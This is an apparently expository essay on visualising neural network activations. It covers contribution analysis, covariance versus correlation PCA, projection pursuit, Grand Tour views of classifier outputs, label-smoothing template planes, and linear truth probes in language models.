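Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, dropped the sign and reported more informative components, but still used the correlation matrix. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, then replaced the correlation matrix with the covariance matrix, which made a larger difference.

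PCA of the correlation matrix is PCA after dividing each column by its standard deviation. For contributions, this cancels the size of the weight. If a unit's activations have standard deviation σ, its contributions through a weight w have standard deviation |w|σ. Dividing by |w|σ leaves the standardized activations, possibly with their sign reversed. The first two rounds of analysis had therefore discarded the size of the output weights, which contributions were used to capture.

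In the two-unit example, both contributions without s would have a variance of 1 after standardizing, so PCA would not rank either axis above the other. The second unit's 92% share depends entirely on using the covariance matrix.

The standardization also affects how much we can infer about learning from the first paper's results. Once it removes the weights, a signed contribution from an input unit depends only on the input and the target. For continuous XOR, multiplying the two inputs by s puts the centres of the four quadrants at (0.3, 0.8), (0.8, 0.3), (−0.8, −0.8) and (−0.3, −0.3), so the four groups already exist before any hidden unit is included in the analysis.

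Shultz and colleagues used the covariance matrix on the same three problems, again with three networks for each. The table compares how they described all three versions, and its shares of variance come from one network per problem.

| Task | Correlation matrix, with s | Correlation matrix, without s | Covariance matrix, without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous XOR | Four quadrants, but no clear role for either component | The two inputs first, the correct output third | The correct output first (44.3%), then the two inputs (26.1% and 25.6%) |
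| Addition and multiplication | Answers and operations separated by three components jointly | Inputs first, with answers and operations scattered over smaller components | The answer first (51.1%), then the operation (20.2%), then the two integers (10.6% and 7.0%) |
| Two spirals | Symmetries, but no separation | No separation | Spirals mostly separated by components 2 and 4 (20.7% and 9.8%) |

The last two columns differ only in the matrix used, so they are the fair comparison. The improvement is greatest for the spirals, where no analysis based on correlations had shown how the networks distinguished the two spirals. Even so, a diagonal line across the plane of components 2 and 4 puts 22 of the 194 points on the wrong side. The network classified all of them correctly, so Shultz and colleagues inferred that other components account for the rest.

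They call the covariance results "more valid" because the components match the task's distinctions more clearly and the three networks for each task gave similar results. The mathematical argument for using covariances is stronger, because an analysis meant to include the weights should not remove them. A clear match with the task is harder to interpret. In the arithmetic network, for example, the component for the operation was strongly associated with the input unit that is 0 for addition and 1 for multiplication. Any contribution from that unit separates the operations perfectly. The 20.2% figure also shows that the network had given the unit sizeable weights.

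Both papers suggest a direct test, removing a hidden unit associated with a component and checking whether the network loses the corresponding ability, but neither reports doing this. The prediction would need some care in a cascade-correlation network, because an early hidden unit's contribution counts only its direct connection to the output, and the unit also affects the output through later units.

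### Large contributions that cancel

Using the covariance matrix makes PCA sensitive to the size of each hidden unit's contribution to the output, but the output depends on the sum of the contributions. Suppose two hidden units contribute (10, −9) and (−10, 11) for two "on" inputs, and (10, −11) and (−10, 9) for two "off" inputs. The sums are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so an output unit with no bias classifies all four inputs correctly. Yet the first principal component accounts for more than 99% of the variance and mixes the two classes, because it follows the large contributions that mostly cancel. The second component almost coincides with the direction of the sum, which determines the output.

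For a single output unit, adding the contributions and the bias always gives the unit's total, as in Bullinaria's projection onto output weights. PCA of the contributions can show how different units combine to produce that total, but the first few components may not show the total itself.

### When to rescale

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, explain that components computed from the covariance matrix change when the units of some variables change, while those computed from the correlation matrix do not. They recommend the correlation matrix when each variable could reasonably have been measured on a different scale. The covariance matrix makes sense when all variables share a unit. In their example, nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth share a unit and have similar variances. The two matrices give similar results, with two components accounting for 95.5% of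 the variance using the covariance matrix and 93.7% using the correlation matrix.

Contributions to one output unit all have the same unit of measurement, since each is an amount added to the same total. This is a good reason to use the covariance matrix. Contributions also do not depend on each unit's scale, which changed the PCA view of the eight points. If a unit's activations grow tenfold and its outgoing weights shrink tenfold, their products stay the same.

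The choice to standardize activations depends on whether differences in spread between units mean anything. Standardizing is defensible when the scales are arbitrary, or when a few units would otherwise hide all the others. But it also gives a unit that barely varies, perhaps only because of noise, as much influence as any other.

This choice is hard to avoid with large language models. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), every transformer it examined has a handful of dimensions whose values are ten to a hundred times the median. If one of 1,000 uncorrelated dimensions also had a hundred times the standard deviation of the others, it would account for about 91% of the variance. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that such "rogue dimensions" dominate measures of similarity between activation vectors and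 often respond to full stops or to the first position in a text. Principal components computed from the covariance matrix could therefore show little except punctuation and position.

Standardizing would bring the other dimensions into view, but it would also understate the influence of the rogue ones. Transformers rescale each activation vector by a measure of its overall size before further processing, and a rogue dimension dominates that measure. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* notes that a small relative error in a rogue dimension's predicted value therefore disturbs every other dimension at the next step. An analyst needs plots with and without standardization to see both the other dimensions and the influence of the rogue ones.

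### Many outputs, many layers

A network with many outputs has many more contributions than activations. Bullinaria's reading network has 300 hidden units and 76 output units, which makes 22,800 columns of contributions. Bullinaria suggests analysing one output unit or one hidden unit at a time. Analysing one output unit still involves 300 columns, and the resulting view applies only to that unit's phoneme.

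The single table of Shultz and colleagues avoids separate analyses, but without the sign, all 76 columns from one hidden unit are multiples of the same activations. PCA of the full table therefore gives the same plot as PCA of the 300 activations after multiplying each by √(w₁² + … + w₇₆²), the length of that unit's list of output weights. A unit that strongly affects one phoneme and a unit that weakly affects many can get the same multiplier, so the plot does not show which outputs a unit affects.

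The signed version has no such shortcut and requires a target for every input. Bullinaria replaced the target's sign with the sign of the output unit's total, which is available for any input. When the network answers correctly, the two signs are the same, so the network's answer still enters the data and can still create separation.

Larger networks bring back the problem of too many outputs. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) studies ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 output classes. Most of its hidden layers do not feed the outputs directly, so there is no single output weight to use. One substitute is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes for a small change in the activation. Melander and colleagues mainly used a refinement that averages gradients over several steps, so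 that the contributions add up to the chosen output. For each image, they measured contributions only to the class with the highest output, which avoided a three-dimensional array like Sanger's.

Melander and colleagues found contributions harder to compress than activations. After averaging over the images of each class, they needed more principal components to capture 95% of the variance in contributions. A two-axis view of contributions would therefore leave out a lot in this network. A channel is a set of hidden units that detect the same feature at different places in the image. To find groups of channels that contribute together, the researchers used sparse autoencoders instead of PCA.

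These groups corresponded more closely to image classes than groups found in the same way from activations. This may be partly because contributions to the top class already depend on which class the network chose. But Melander and colleagues also ran the kind of test that Shultz and colleagues had proposed, removing the channels most prominent in a group and measuring accuracy on the corresponding class. They could abolish recognition of the class by removing fewer channels when the groups were based on contributions than when they were based on activations. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

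## Moving views, and planes chosen by class

PCA, CDA and contribution analysis each show the space along only a few computed axes. An analyst could instead use a computer to look at many views in turn and stop at an interesting one. Random views work badly for this in a wide layer, because nearly all of them look alike.

### Why most views show a featureless cloud

Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that under suitable conditions most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. Along one axis the points form a bell curve, and on two axes they form a round blob. Meckes (2009), in *Approximation of Projections of Random Vectors*, states the one-axis version for n points in d dimensions. It has two conditions, which have to hold ever more closely as n and d grow:

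- Nearly all points are about equally far from the origin, with |x|² close to σ²d for some constant σ.
- Nearly all pairs of points are almost perpendicular, with x·y small compared with d.

For a fixed point x and a random direction θ of length 1, the projection θ·x is nearly Gaussian, with variance |x|²/d. The first condition makes this variance about σ² for almost every point. The second makes the projections of two different points almost independent. Together, the conditions are enough to make the n projections onto a single θ behave like independent draws from one Gaussian, whatever shape the data have in the full space.

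According to Duembgen (2024) in *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings*, the view is a mixture of round Gaussians of different widths if the points lie at different distances from the origin. Meckes extends the result to views with several axes, including ordinary scatter plots.

The effect can hide very distinct groups. Suppose two equal-sized groups of activation vectors in 1,000 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their means are 10 apart. Along the line through the means, the groups hardly overlap. Along a random direction, the typical gap between the means is 10/√1000, or about 0.3 standard deviations, so the plot shows a single cloud. PCA would find the groups given enough points, because the variance is 26 along the line through the means and 1 in every perpendicular direction. The first principal component would still have only 2.5% of the total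 variance.

A trained classifier can violate the second condition. If ten equally common classes form tight clusters, about one pair of points in ten comes from the same class and is far from perpendicular. Random views of a layer like this can look lumpy, but they are still unlikely to show any particular distinction well.

### Searching for a view

Friedman and Tukey's 1974 paper, *A Projection Pursuit Algorithm for Exploratory Data Analysis*, proposed automating the search. Projection pursuit gives each view a score, called an index, and adjusts the axes in small steps to raise it. Friedman and Tukey had noticed that people who steered a display by hand looked for views with many points very close together and a large overall spread. Their index multiplied a measure of this closeness by a measure of the spread.

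Jones and Sibson (1987), in *What is Projection Pursuit?*, point out that PCA is projection pursuit with the share of variance as its index. They call it "something of a blunt instrument". CDA is also projection pursuit if the index may use labels, since it maximizes B/S.

Jones and Sibson preferred to define an uninteresting view and search for the greatest departure from it. They first rescaled the data to have variance 1 in every direction, which removed everything PCA could find. For each direction, they estimated the density f of the projected points and computed ∫ f log f. Among all densities with mean 0 and variance 1, the Gaussian gives the lowest value, so a high value means the view is far from Gaussian. They also showed that the density part of Friedman and Tukey's index is roughly ∫ f², which is lowest for a density shaped like a parabola. That part of the index therefore increases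 with any departure from that shape, not only with clustering.

Projection pursuit needs no labels, but it requires a choice of index, and the search can stop at a view that is only better than its neighbours. It is also more likely than CDA to show structure that arose by chance. In Bullinaria's test with 160 points and 300 hidden units, some axis put each of two random groups on a single value. CDA is restricted to the groups it is given, but projection pursuit can use any grouping that looks good, so with too few points it can find perfect clusters in noise. Since there are no labels to shuffle as a check, an analyst could run the same search on random Gaussian points, with as many points and dimensions as the real data, and compare the best scores.

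### A tour of the output layer

The Grand Tour, which Daniel Asimov described in 1985, is an animation that moves smoothly between views and eventually comes close to every possible one, leaving the viewer to judge them. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger applied it to image classifiers in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020).

For each frame, the program rotates all the points about the origin in the full space and then draws two of their coordinates. It can build the rotation by combining turns, each in the plane of two axes. Ten axes form 45 pairs, and each pair gets an angle that grows at its own random speed. Because the angles change smoothly, the viewer can follow individual points from one frame to the next.

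The number of possible views limits the method. In n dimensions, the chance that a random plane captures at least half of a given vector's squared length is (1/2)^((n−2)/2). For ten dimensions this is 1 in 16, so a tour soon shows any given direction reasonably well. For the 70 hidden units of Elman's network, it is about 1 in 17 billion, so a viewer would in practice never see a particular unit's weight vector turn into the plane of the screen.

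Li and colleagues therefore also let the viewer steer. Each of the n axes has a handle on the screen, at the position aᵢ where a point with a 1 on that axis and 0 on all others would appear. A point x then appears at

x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + xₙaₙ.

Dragging a handle changes the projection, and the other handles must also move for the view to remain a projection onto two perpendicular directions. Wejchert and Tesauro's diagram of six weights used the same sum, but with fixed spokes in place of handles.

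The handles are easiest to interpret in the output layer. The classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns the totals z of the output units, known as logits, into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

Each pₖ is the network's confidence in one class. An image classified with full confidence lies on the handle of its class, and an image with confidence split evenly between two classes lies halfway between their handles.

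Because the projection is linear, a given change in the outputs moves a point by the same weighted sum of handles, wherever the point starts. If the output for an image changes from 0.9 for "8" and 0.1 for "1" to the reverse, its point moves towards "1" by 80% of the distance between the two handles. A viewer can work back from a movement to the changes in the outputs that could have caused it. One view is not enough to identify a single change, because it gives only two numbers and ten outputs that sum to 1 can vary in nine independent ways. Five different views of the same movement are generally enough.

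### Digits 1 and 7

Li and colleagues recorded the activations of one of the networks over 99 epochs as it learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The training error fell steadily except around epochs 14 and 21, where it went almost flat and then dropped again. Separate error curves for each digit showed why. The network learned eight digits early on, but recognised 1 only from about epoch 14 and 7 only from about epoch 21.

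In a suitable linear view of the ten outputs, the points for 1 move to their own handle at the first of these times, and the points for 7 move to theirs at the second. The view can stay fixed throughout training, so that any movement on screen comes from a change in the network's outputs.

Li and colleagues compared this with two popular nonlinear maps. t-SNE arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours in the full space stay close, and gives little weight to larger distances. UMAP has a similar aim. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and lays out the resulting graph. In both, the position of each point depends on all the others. Although only one digit's outputs had changed substantially between epochs 13 and 14, all the points moved, and that digit's change was hard to spot. The maps also differed considerably between epochs 30, 31 and 32, even though the network had begun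 to stabilise.

The error curves confirm what the linear view shows, but anyone who thought to plot the error for each digit would find the same two events without a projection. The example shows that a linear view can display a sudden change clearly, but not how often a viewer would discover one without already knowing about it.

PCA is of little use in this layer. If the ten digits are equally common and the network classifies all of them with full confidence, the covariance matrix has nine equal eigenvalues of 0.1 and one of zero. Any two perpendicular directions in the space of those nine then hold 22% of the variance, so PCA gives no basis for choosing one pair over another. CDA with the digits as labels has the same problem, because every group has collapsed to one point and B/S is 1 along every axis that separates any groups. A tour doesn't require choosing a pair, but the viewer has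 to watch it and remember earlier views.

### Reading confusions from a triangle

A second network classified small pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. Li and colleagues dragged the handles for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots into a triangle. Most of the points lay near its edges, which means that the network's uncertainty was usually between two kinds of footwear and rarely among all three. Points for pullovers, coats and shirts also filled the inside of their triangle, which showed confusion among all three classes. UMAP separated the three kinds of footwear but did not show whether the confusion was between two classes or three.

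A triangle can still mislead. If the handles for pullover, coat and shirt are symmetrical about the centre of the screen and the other seven lie at the centre, an image that the network confidently classifies as a dress appears in the same place as one split evenly between those three classes. Colouring the points by class and turning the view both help.

The choice of layer also matters. Li and colleagues gradually altered 89 pictures of the digit 8 until the digit network classified them as 0. In the softmax layer, the points moved from the handle for 8 to the handle for 0, some through the centre. In the layer before the softmax, they stopped near the boundary between the two classes and formed a sheet separate from the real zeros. The softmax hides this difference for the same reason that Bullinaria's sigmoid units gave nearly the same output for totals of 10 and 30.

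Earlier layers pose another problem, because the next layer may rotate the whole cloud without changing how its points are arranged. For example, a layer that reverses the sign of every activation would send all the points through the centre of the screen. Any linear layer amounts to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation. Since a tour rotates the data anyway, Li and colleagues removed the layer's own rotations and animated only the stretch. Aligning the layers this way let them trace the separation of footwear from other clothing back to layer 5.

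They recommend nonlinear maps for seeing which points form clusters, because such maps make better use of two dimensions. These maps need an untrained network for comparison, as the scene encoders did. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, made t-SNE maps of 2,000 handwritten digits and measured what share of each point's six nearest neighbours in the map belonged to the same class. The average was 89% for the raw images and 84% for the last hidden layer of a network with random weights. Distinct clusters were present before training, though training improved the separation dramatically.

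### The plane through three class templates

Output weights can fix the view in advance. Bullinaria used them to plot the totals of two phoneme units against each other. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) used them to compare networks trained on the same task with slightly different targets.

Ordinary training uses a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing takes a fraction α of the correct class's target and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the targets become 0.91 and 0.01. A softmax produces these values when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln 91, or about 4.5. With ordinary targets, a larger gap always lowers the error, and the gaps to different wrong classes need not be equal.

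Müller and colleagues call the weight vector wₖ of each output unit the template of its class. The squared distance from an activation vector x to a template is

|x − wₖ|² = |x|² − 2x·wₖ + |wₖ|².

If all templates have the same length, the class with the highest logit is the one with the nearest template. (The paper includes the bias by appending it to wₖ and a 1 to x.) Label smoothing should therefore pull each activation vector towards the template for its correct class and keep it equally far from the others.

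To see whether it does, they choose three classes and project the activation vectors of images from those classes onto the plane through the three templates. The difference between two classes' logits is x·(w₁ − w₂), and w₁ − w₂ lies in the plane. The view therefore shows exactly which of the three classes has the highest logit for each image, and by how much. The boundaries between the classes are three straight lines that meet at a point.

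Without smoothing, images of airplanes, automobiles and birds formed broad clusters. With smoothing, the clusters were tight and sat at the corners of a regular triangle, although the two networks were almost equally accurate (86.8% and 86.7%). Two larger networks on other image datasets gave similar pictures. Another view showed toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a kind of fish. Without smoothing, the points varied continuously between the poodles and the tench, so a poodle's position showed how closely the network's representation of it resembled that of a tench. With smoothing, the two breeds lay along an arc at a nearly constant distance from the tench template.

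The clusters are expected to separate, as in Bullinaria's output-weight plots. Their tightness is more informative, because the two networks differ only in their training targets and the same rule determines both views.

Müller and colleagues inferred that smoothing erases information about how an image resembles the wrong classes. They tested this without plots, using distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher", including the small ones for wrong classes. If smoothing removes the differences among those small values, a student should gain little from a teacher trained with smoothing. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, students of ordinary teachers did better than students that learned directly from smoothed labels. Students of teachers trained with smoothing did no better than those that learned directly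 from smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse, even though smoothing had made the teachers more accurate.

This is good evidence that something is missing from the smoothed network's outputs. It doesn't show that the clusters are tight throughout hidden unit space, because the plane omits every direction that leaves the differences between the three logits unchanged. Müller and colleagues cite an earlier finding that label smoothing makes a network's final layers less useful for new tasks, which suggests that something is missing outside the plane too. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, in networks trained on handwritten digits with label smoothing, most units in the last hidden layer each respond mainly to one digit. This would also produce tight clusters in the template plane.

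Like CDA, this method requires class labels. It also requires the output weights and a choice of three classes. The axes do not depend on the plotted points, so plotting only 300 images from a wide layer cannot produce the false separation that CDA finds in small samples. However, the network learned its weights from the training images, so those images may look better separated than new ones. Müller and colleagues plotted both, and in one network trained with label smoothing, a cluster that was tight for training images spread towards the centre for new images. The view also omits every class outside the chosen three, so if trucks are left out, an automobile that the network mistakes for a truck can look correctly classified.

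Having many classes creates another difficulty, because K templates can all be equally far apart only in a space of at least K − 1 dimensions. A translation network that Müller and colleagues also examined had about 30,000 possible output tokens but only 512 dimensions, so its templates could not all be equally far apart.

### An axis for each class

*Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (Hoyt and Owen, 2021) visualizes intermediate layers, which have no output weights of their own. In a PCA of all ten CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cars, ships and trucks overlapped. A PCA of those four classes alone separated them better, but every new selection of classes would need its own PCA.

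They instead computed one axis for each class, the first principal component of that class's activation vectors. This is the direction in which members of the class vary most, nearly the opposite of the directions CDA selects. The choice worked in the late layers because each class formed a long streak pointing away from a common core, and the axis ran along the streak.

It would fail on the earlier example with eight points, because both groups vary most along the first coordinate and would get the same axis. Similarly, the axes for cars and trucks were almost parallel in the early layers of the photograph network.

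Hoyt and Owen then made a guided tour, an animation that turns smoothly between views chosen in advance. Each view contained the axes of two classes, with the second adjusted to be perpendicular to the first. For comparison, they made a tour of random views within the space of the ten class axes. The ten comets were visible in the random tour, but it was hard to see how they related to each other. The guided tour showed, for example, that trucks and airplanes formed perpendicular streaks, while the truck streak bent towards the cars.

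The class axes also revealed differences that the labels ignore. In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, bags fell into two groups along their axis from an early layer onwards, with raised-handle bags at one end and bags with a flat strap or none at the other. t-SNE maps, which use no labels, showed the same two groups in early layers, but the groups had merged in the last layers. The sandal axis separated flat sandals from high-heeled ones in middle layers, although t-SNE had not shown two clear groups. CDA with the ten clothing labels would tend to hide both differences.

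These cases complicate another use of the axes, ranking images from most to least typical of their class. Position along the bag axis seems to indicate the kind of bag at least as much as how bag-like the picture is.

The photograph network rearranged cars and trucks considerably between layers 30 and 46, with little gain in how well the classes could be told apart. Trucks had mostly positive values on the car axis in layer 30 and negative values by layer 46. Hoyt and Owen interpret this as the network pushing two similar classes apart. But they had also trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer to distinguish the ten classes, and its accuracy on new images hardly improved after layer 30.

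## True and false statements in language models

An image classifier has an output unit for each class, and the weights of those units can supply the axes of a plot. A language model's output units score the tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next, and none of them scores whether a statement is true. Researchers who want to see whether the model separates true statements from false ones therefore have to find axes in its hidden layers.

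A transformer computes an activation vector for every token of a text at every layer. The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that depends only on the token. Each layer adds to it, partly using information from earlier tokens. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the vector has 2,560 entries and passes through 34 layers. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 340 vectors, not counting the embeddings, and the analyst has to pick a token and a layer before picking axes.

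### Simple statements from fixed templates

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used an experiment to choose which token's activations to study. They asked LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters to judge statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They then replaced one activation vector at a time with its counterpart from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the model's output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The replacement had an effect at the city's name, at the statement's last word and the full stop after it, and at the end of the prompt. They looked at the full stop for a representation of whether the statement was true, because it comes after the whole statement but before the request for an answer.

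The plots would have looked different if they had used activations from a neighbouring token. At the last word of each statement, the leading principal components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that statements ending in "China" formed one cluster whether they were true or false.

The statements came from templates. Some placed a city in a country, some translated a Spanish word, and some compared two numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other datasets contained these statements negated with "not" or joined in pairs with "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in proportion to their frequency in the true statements, so that the country alone did not indicate whether a statement was true. They also restricted the numbers to between fifty and a hundred, because with a wider range the size of the numbers dominated the leading components. For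 harder tests, they adapted three collections from earlier research, whose statements are more varied and sometimes ambiguous.

In the two larger models, true and false statements separated along the first two principal components of each template dataset. PCA used no labels, so it could not have created the separation by fitting them. But statements built from a fixed template vary in few ways besides truth, and Marks and Tegmark had deliberately removed one of those other sources of variation. The plots show that truth accounts for much of the spread in these datasets, but the same direction could account for much less in ordinary text, where topic, length and style all vary.

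### Axes that point different ways

The first component of the city statements also separated true from false statements in several other datasets, including the more varied collections. Other pairs of datasets did not separate true from false in the same direction. In the smallest model, the number comparisons clustered by words such as "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements each separated by truth, but the true statements of one kind lay on the same side as the false statements of the other. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the true statements of both kinds lay on the same side.

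City statements and their negations showed a similar change across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. The axes separating true from false statements in the two sets pointed in opposite directions in early layers, were perpendicular around layer 12, and lined up later.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents two properties that are easy to confuse, truth and close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and also in "Beijing is not in China", which is false. Suppose that the two properties have perpendicular directions, and that true and false city statements differ by a along the truth direction and by b along the association direction. The difference between true and false is then (a, b) for the plain statements and (a, −b) for the negated ones. The cosine of the angle between these two differences is

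(a² − b²)/(a² + b²).

If association is much stronger than truth, the cosine is close to −1 and the axes point in nearly opposite directions. If the two are equally strong, the axes are perpendicular, and if truth is much stronger, they nearly align. A gradual increase in a relative to b would therefore produce all three arrangements in the observed order, even if neither underlying direction changed.

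An analyst who combines statements with their negations should get a direction in which association cancels out, because the average of (a, b) and (a, −b) is (a, 0).

### The difference of means and the canonical axis

Marks and Tegmark used the labels to find a direction δ, subtracting the mean activation vector of the false statements from that of the true ones. The position of a statement x along this direction is δ·x. To classify new statements from the same dataset, they replaced δ with Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the points around their group's mean. They point out that this correction gives linear discriminant analysis, or CDA.

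The definitions of B and W show why. With n₁ true and n₂ false statements, N in total, the true mean lies at m + (n₂/N)δ and the false mean at m − (n₁/N)δ. Substituting these into the definition of B gives

B = (n₁n₂/N) δδᵀ.

For any direction v, δᵀv is a single number, so Bv is a multiple of δ. The CDA condition W⁻¹Bv = λv then implies that v is a multiple of W⁻¹δ. Since W = NΣ, the canonical axis is a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ.

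The correction tilts the axis away from directions in which statements with the same truth value vary a lot. This helps to separate the groups but can spoil an intervention. If a unit in the next layer has weights w, adding δ to an activation vector changes the unit's total by w·δ, which is the difference between the unit's average totals for true and false statements. Adding Σ⁻¹δ instead changes the total by w·Σ⁻¹δ, which can have the opposite sign to that difference.

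This happened in the four-point example with output weights (20, 30), where a push along the CDA axis (1, −1) made the output unit favour the wrong group. The difference of means is (2, 0). Adding it to group B's point (−0.8, 0.2) gives (1.2, 0.2), a point in group A, and raises the output unit's total from −10 to 30.

Researchers more often train probes with logistic regression, which fits a sigmoid to the labels. Marks and Tegmark prove that this method also finds the direction Σ⁻¹δ when both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance and the data are unlimited. A logistic probe can therefore have the same weakness as CDA.

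### Do the directions work on new kinds of statement?

The dataset of negated Spanish translations has only 354 statements, far fewer than the layer has dimensions, so some axis would separate them perfectly however they were labeled. Testing a probe on a different dataset removes this problem and shows whether the probe detects something more general than a feature of one template.

Marks and Tegmark compared probes built with the difference of means, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search, which needs pairs of statements with opposite truth values but no labels for which one is true. In the two larger models, all three kinds of probe classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly after training only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. This is a demanding test because the two sets differ in topic and wording.

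Adding negations to the city statements also improved transfer, as expected if they cancel the effect of association. But most of the gain was on negated Spanish translations, so the probes may have benefited mainly from seeing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark had reason to include negated statements, because Levinstein and Herrmann had found that an earlier truth probe failed on them.

A probe could also succeed by detecting probable text. In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of a Spanish translation correlates at 0.95 with the log probability that the model assigns to the statement. For negated translations, the correlation is −0.89. To test this explanation, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely one. These probes did well on the plain Spanish translations, but worse than chance on datasets where true statements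 tend to be improbable. The probes trained on true and false statements must therefore have used something other than the probability of the text. Because all the statements are simple and uncontroversial, Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that "commonly believed" would fit the results as well as "true".

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why predicting text might produce such a direction. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model that can distinguish the two kinds of text will predict the rest better. They trained a one-layer transformer on data of this kind. It memorised individual facts within a few steps, and only much later separated true from false linearly. They report supporting experiments in pretrained language models. On this account, the direction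 could indicate how reliable the surrounding text is, which helps the model predict text whether or not it is about cities.

### Pushing a statement from false to true

Marks and Tegmark also gave the two larger models a false Spanish translation, added one of the directions to the activation vectors at the end of the statement, and measured how much more the models favoured "TRUE". An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model favoured "TRUE" as strongly for false statements as for true ones.

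| Statements that supplied the direction | Logistic regression, 13B | Difference of means, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Difference of means, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

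They also ran the opposite experiment, pushing true statements towards false. If we leave out the last row, the difference of means had a larger effect than logistic regression in 14 of the 16 comparisons, even though the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish translations about equally well.

Part of this advantage may come from the length of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that the push moved the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by that direction's own probe. The push is δ itself for the difference of means, but for any other direction it is only the part of δ along that direction, which is shorter. Comparing pushes of equal length would show how much of the advantage remains.

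Directions that classified statements well did not always have a strong effect. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from "larger than" statements alone had a stronger effect than the direction from "larger than" and "smaller than" statements combined, although Marks and Tegmark report that the combined set gave more accurate probes. The direction from likely and unlikely text also had a large effect, even though it performed poorly as a truth probe. Marks and Tegmark suspect that this is because truth and probability almost coincide in the Spanish translations. If so, the experiment cannot distinguish a truth direction from a probability direction. Repeating it on the negated translations, where truth and probability conflict, would be more informative.

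### A component that measures vector length

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, examined the difference between coherent statements, which need not be true, and statements that are contradictory, paradoxical or otherwise hard to make sense of. Lee started from 17 cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. For each case he wrote the statement, three variations, and a coherent control such as "A square is drawn inside a circle". This gave 85 prompts: 17 coherent, 24 contradictory, 32 paradoxical and 12 "underdetermined", meaning genuine puzzles that do not entail a contradiction.

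Gemma 3 4B had to choose one of the four labels for each prompt. It gave the expected label in 55.3% of cases and answered "paradox" 58 times. Lee recorded the activation vector at the last token before the answer and ran a separate PCA at each of four layers.

The share of variance in the first two principal components rose from 59.5% at layer 0 to 94.3% at layer 12, then fell to 74.4% by layer 18 and to 52.4% by layer 33. This share is the usual measure of how faithful a plot is, and it is highest at layer 12 mostly because the activation vectors there differ in length. The first component alone held 92.2% of the variance at that layer, and its correlation with vector length was 0.99995. When Lee rescaled all the vectors to length 1 and repeated the PCA, the first component's share fell to 26.1%.

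A made-up example shows how vector length can dominate a principal component plot. Group A consists of the vectors (100, 1) and (140, 1.4), and group B of (100, −1) and (140, −1.4). The first coordinate has a variance of 400 and the second about 1.5, so the first principal component accounts for 99.6% of the total variance and orders the points by length, with the groups mixed. After the vectors are rescaled to length 1, all four have the same first coordinate, and the second is about 0.01 for A and −0.01 for B, so the only remaining component separates the groups perfectly.

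Differences in length have little direct effect on the next layer, because it rescales each vector first. Length still has an indirect effect, since adding the same amount to a long vector turns it less than a short one. An analyst studying which differences affect the next layer should therefore look at rescaled vectors as well. Rescaling each vector differs from standardizing each unit before PCA. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, rescale vectors because a few very long ones often kept their independent component analysis from converging. Like projection pursuit, this method searches for directions along which the points are far from Gaussian. With a million activation vectors per layer from GPT-2 Small, the strict version of their procedure succeeded in two of 12 layers without rescaling and in eight with it.

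The four labels did not form four clusters in any of Lee's plots. At layer 12, the view mostly shows length, so the lack of clusters is weak evidence about the labels. At the other layers, it shows that the labels do not explain the largest differences between the prompts. The model's answers did not follow the labels closely either, so there was no strong reason to expect four clusters.

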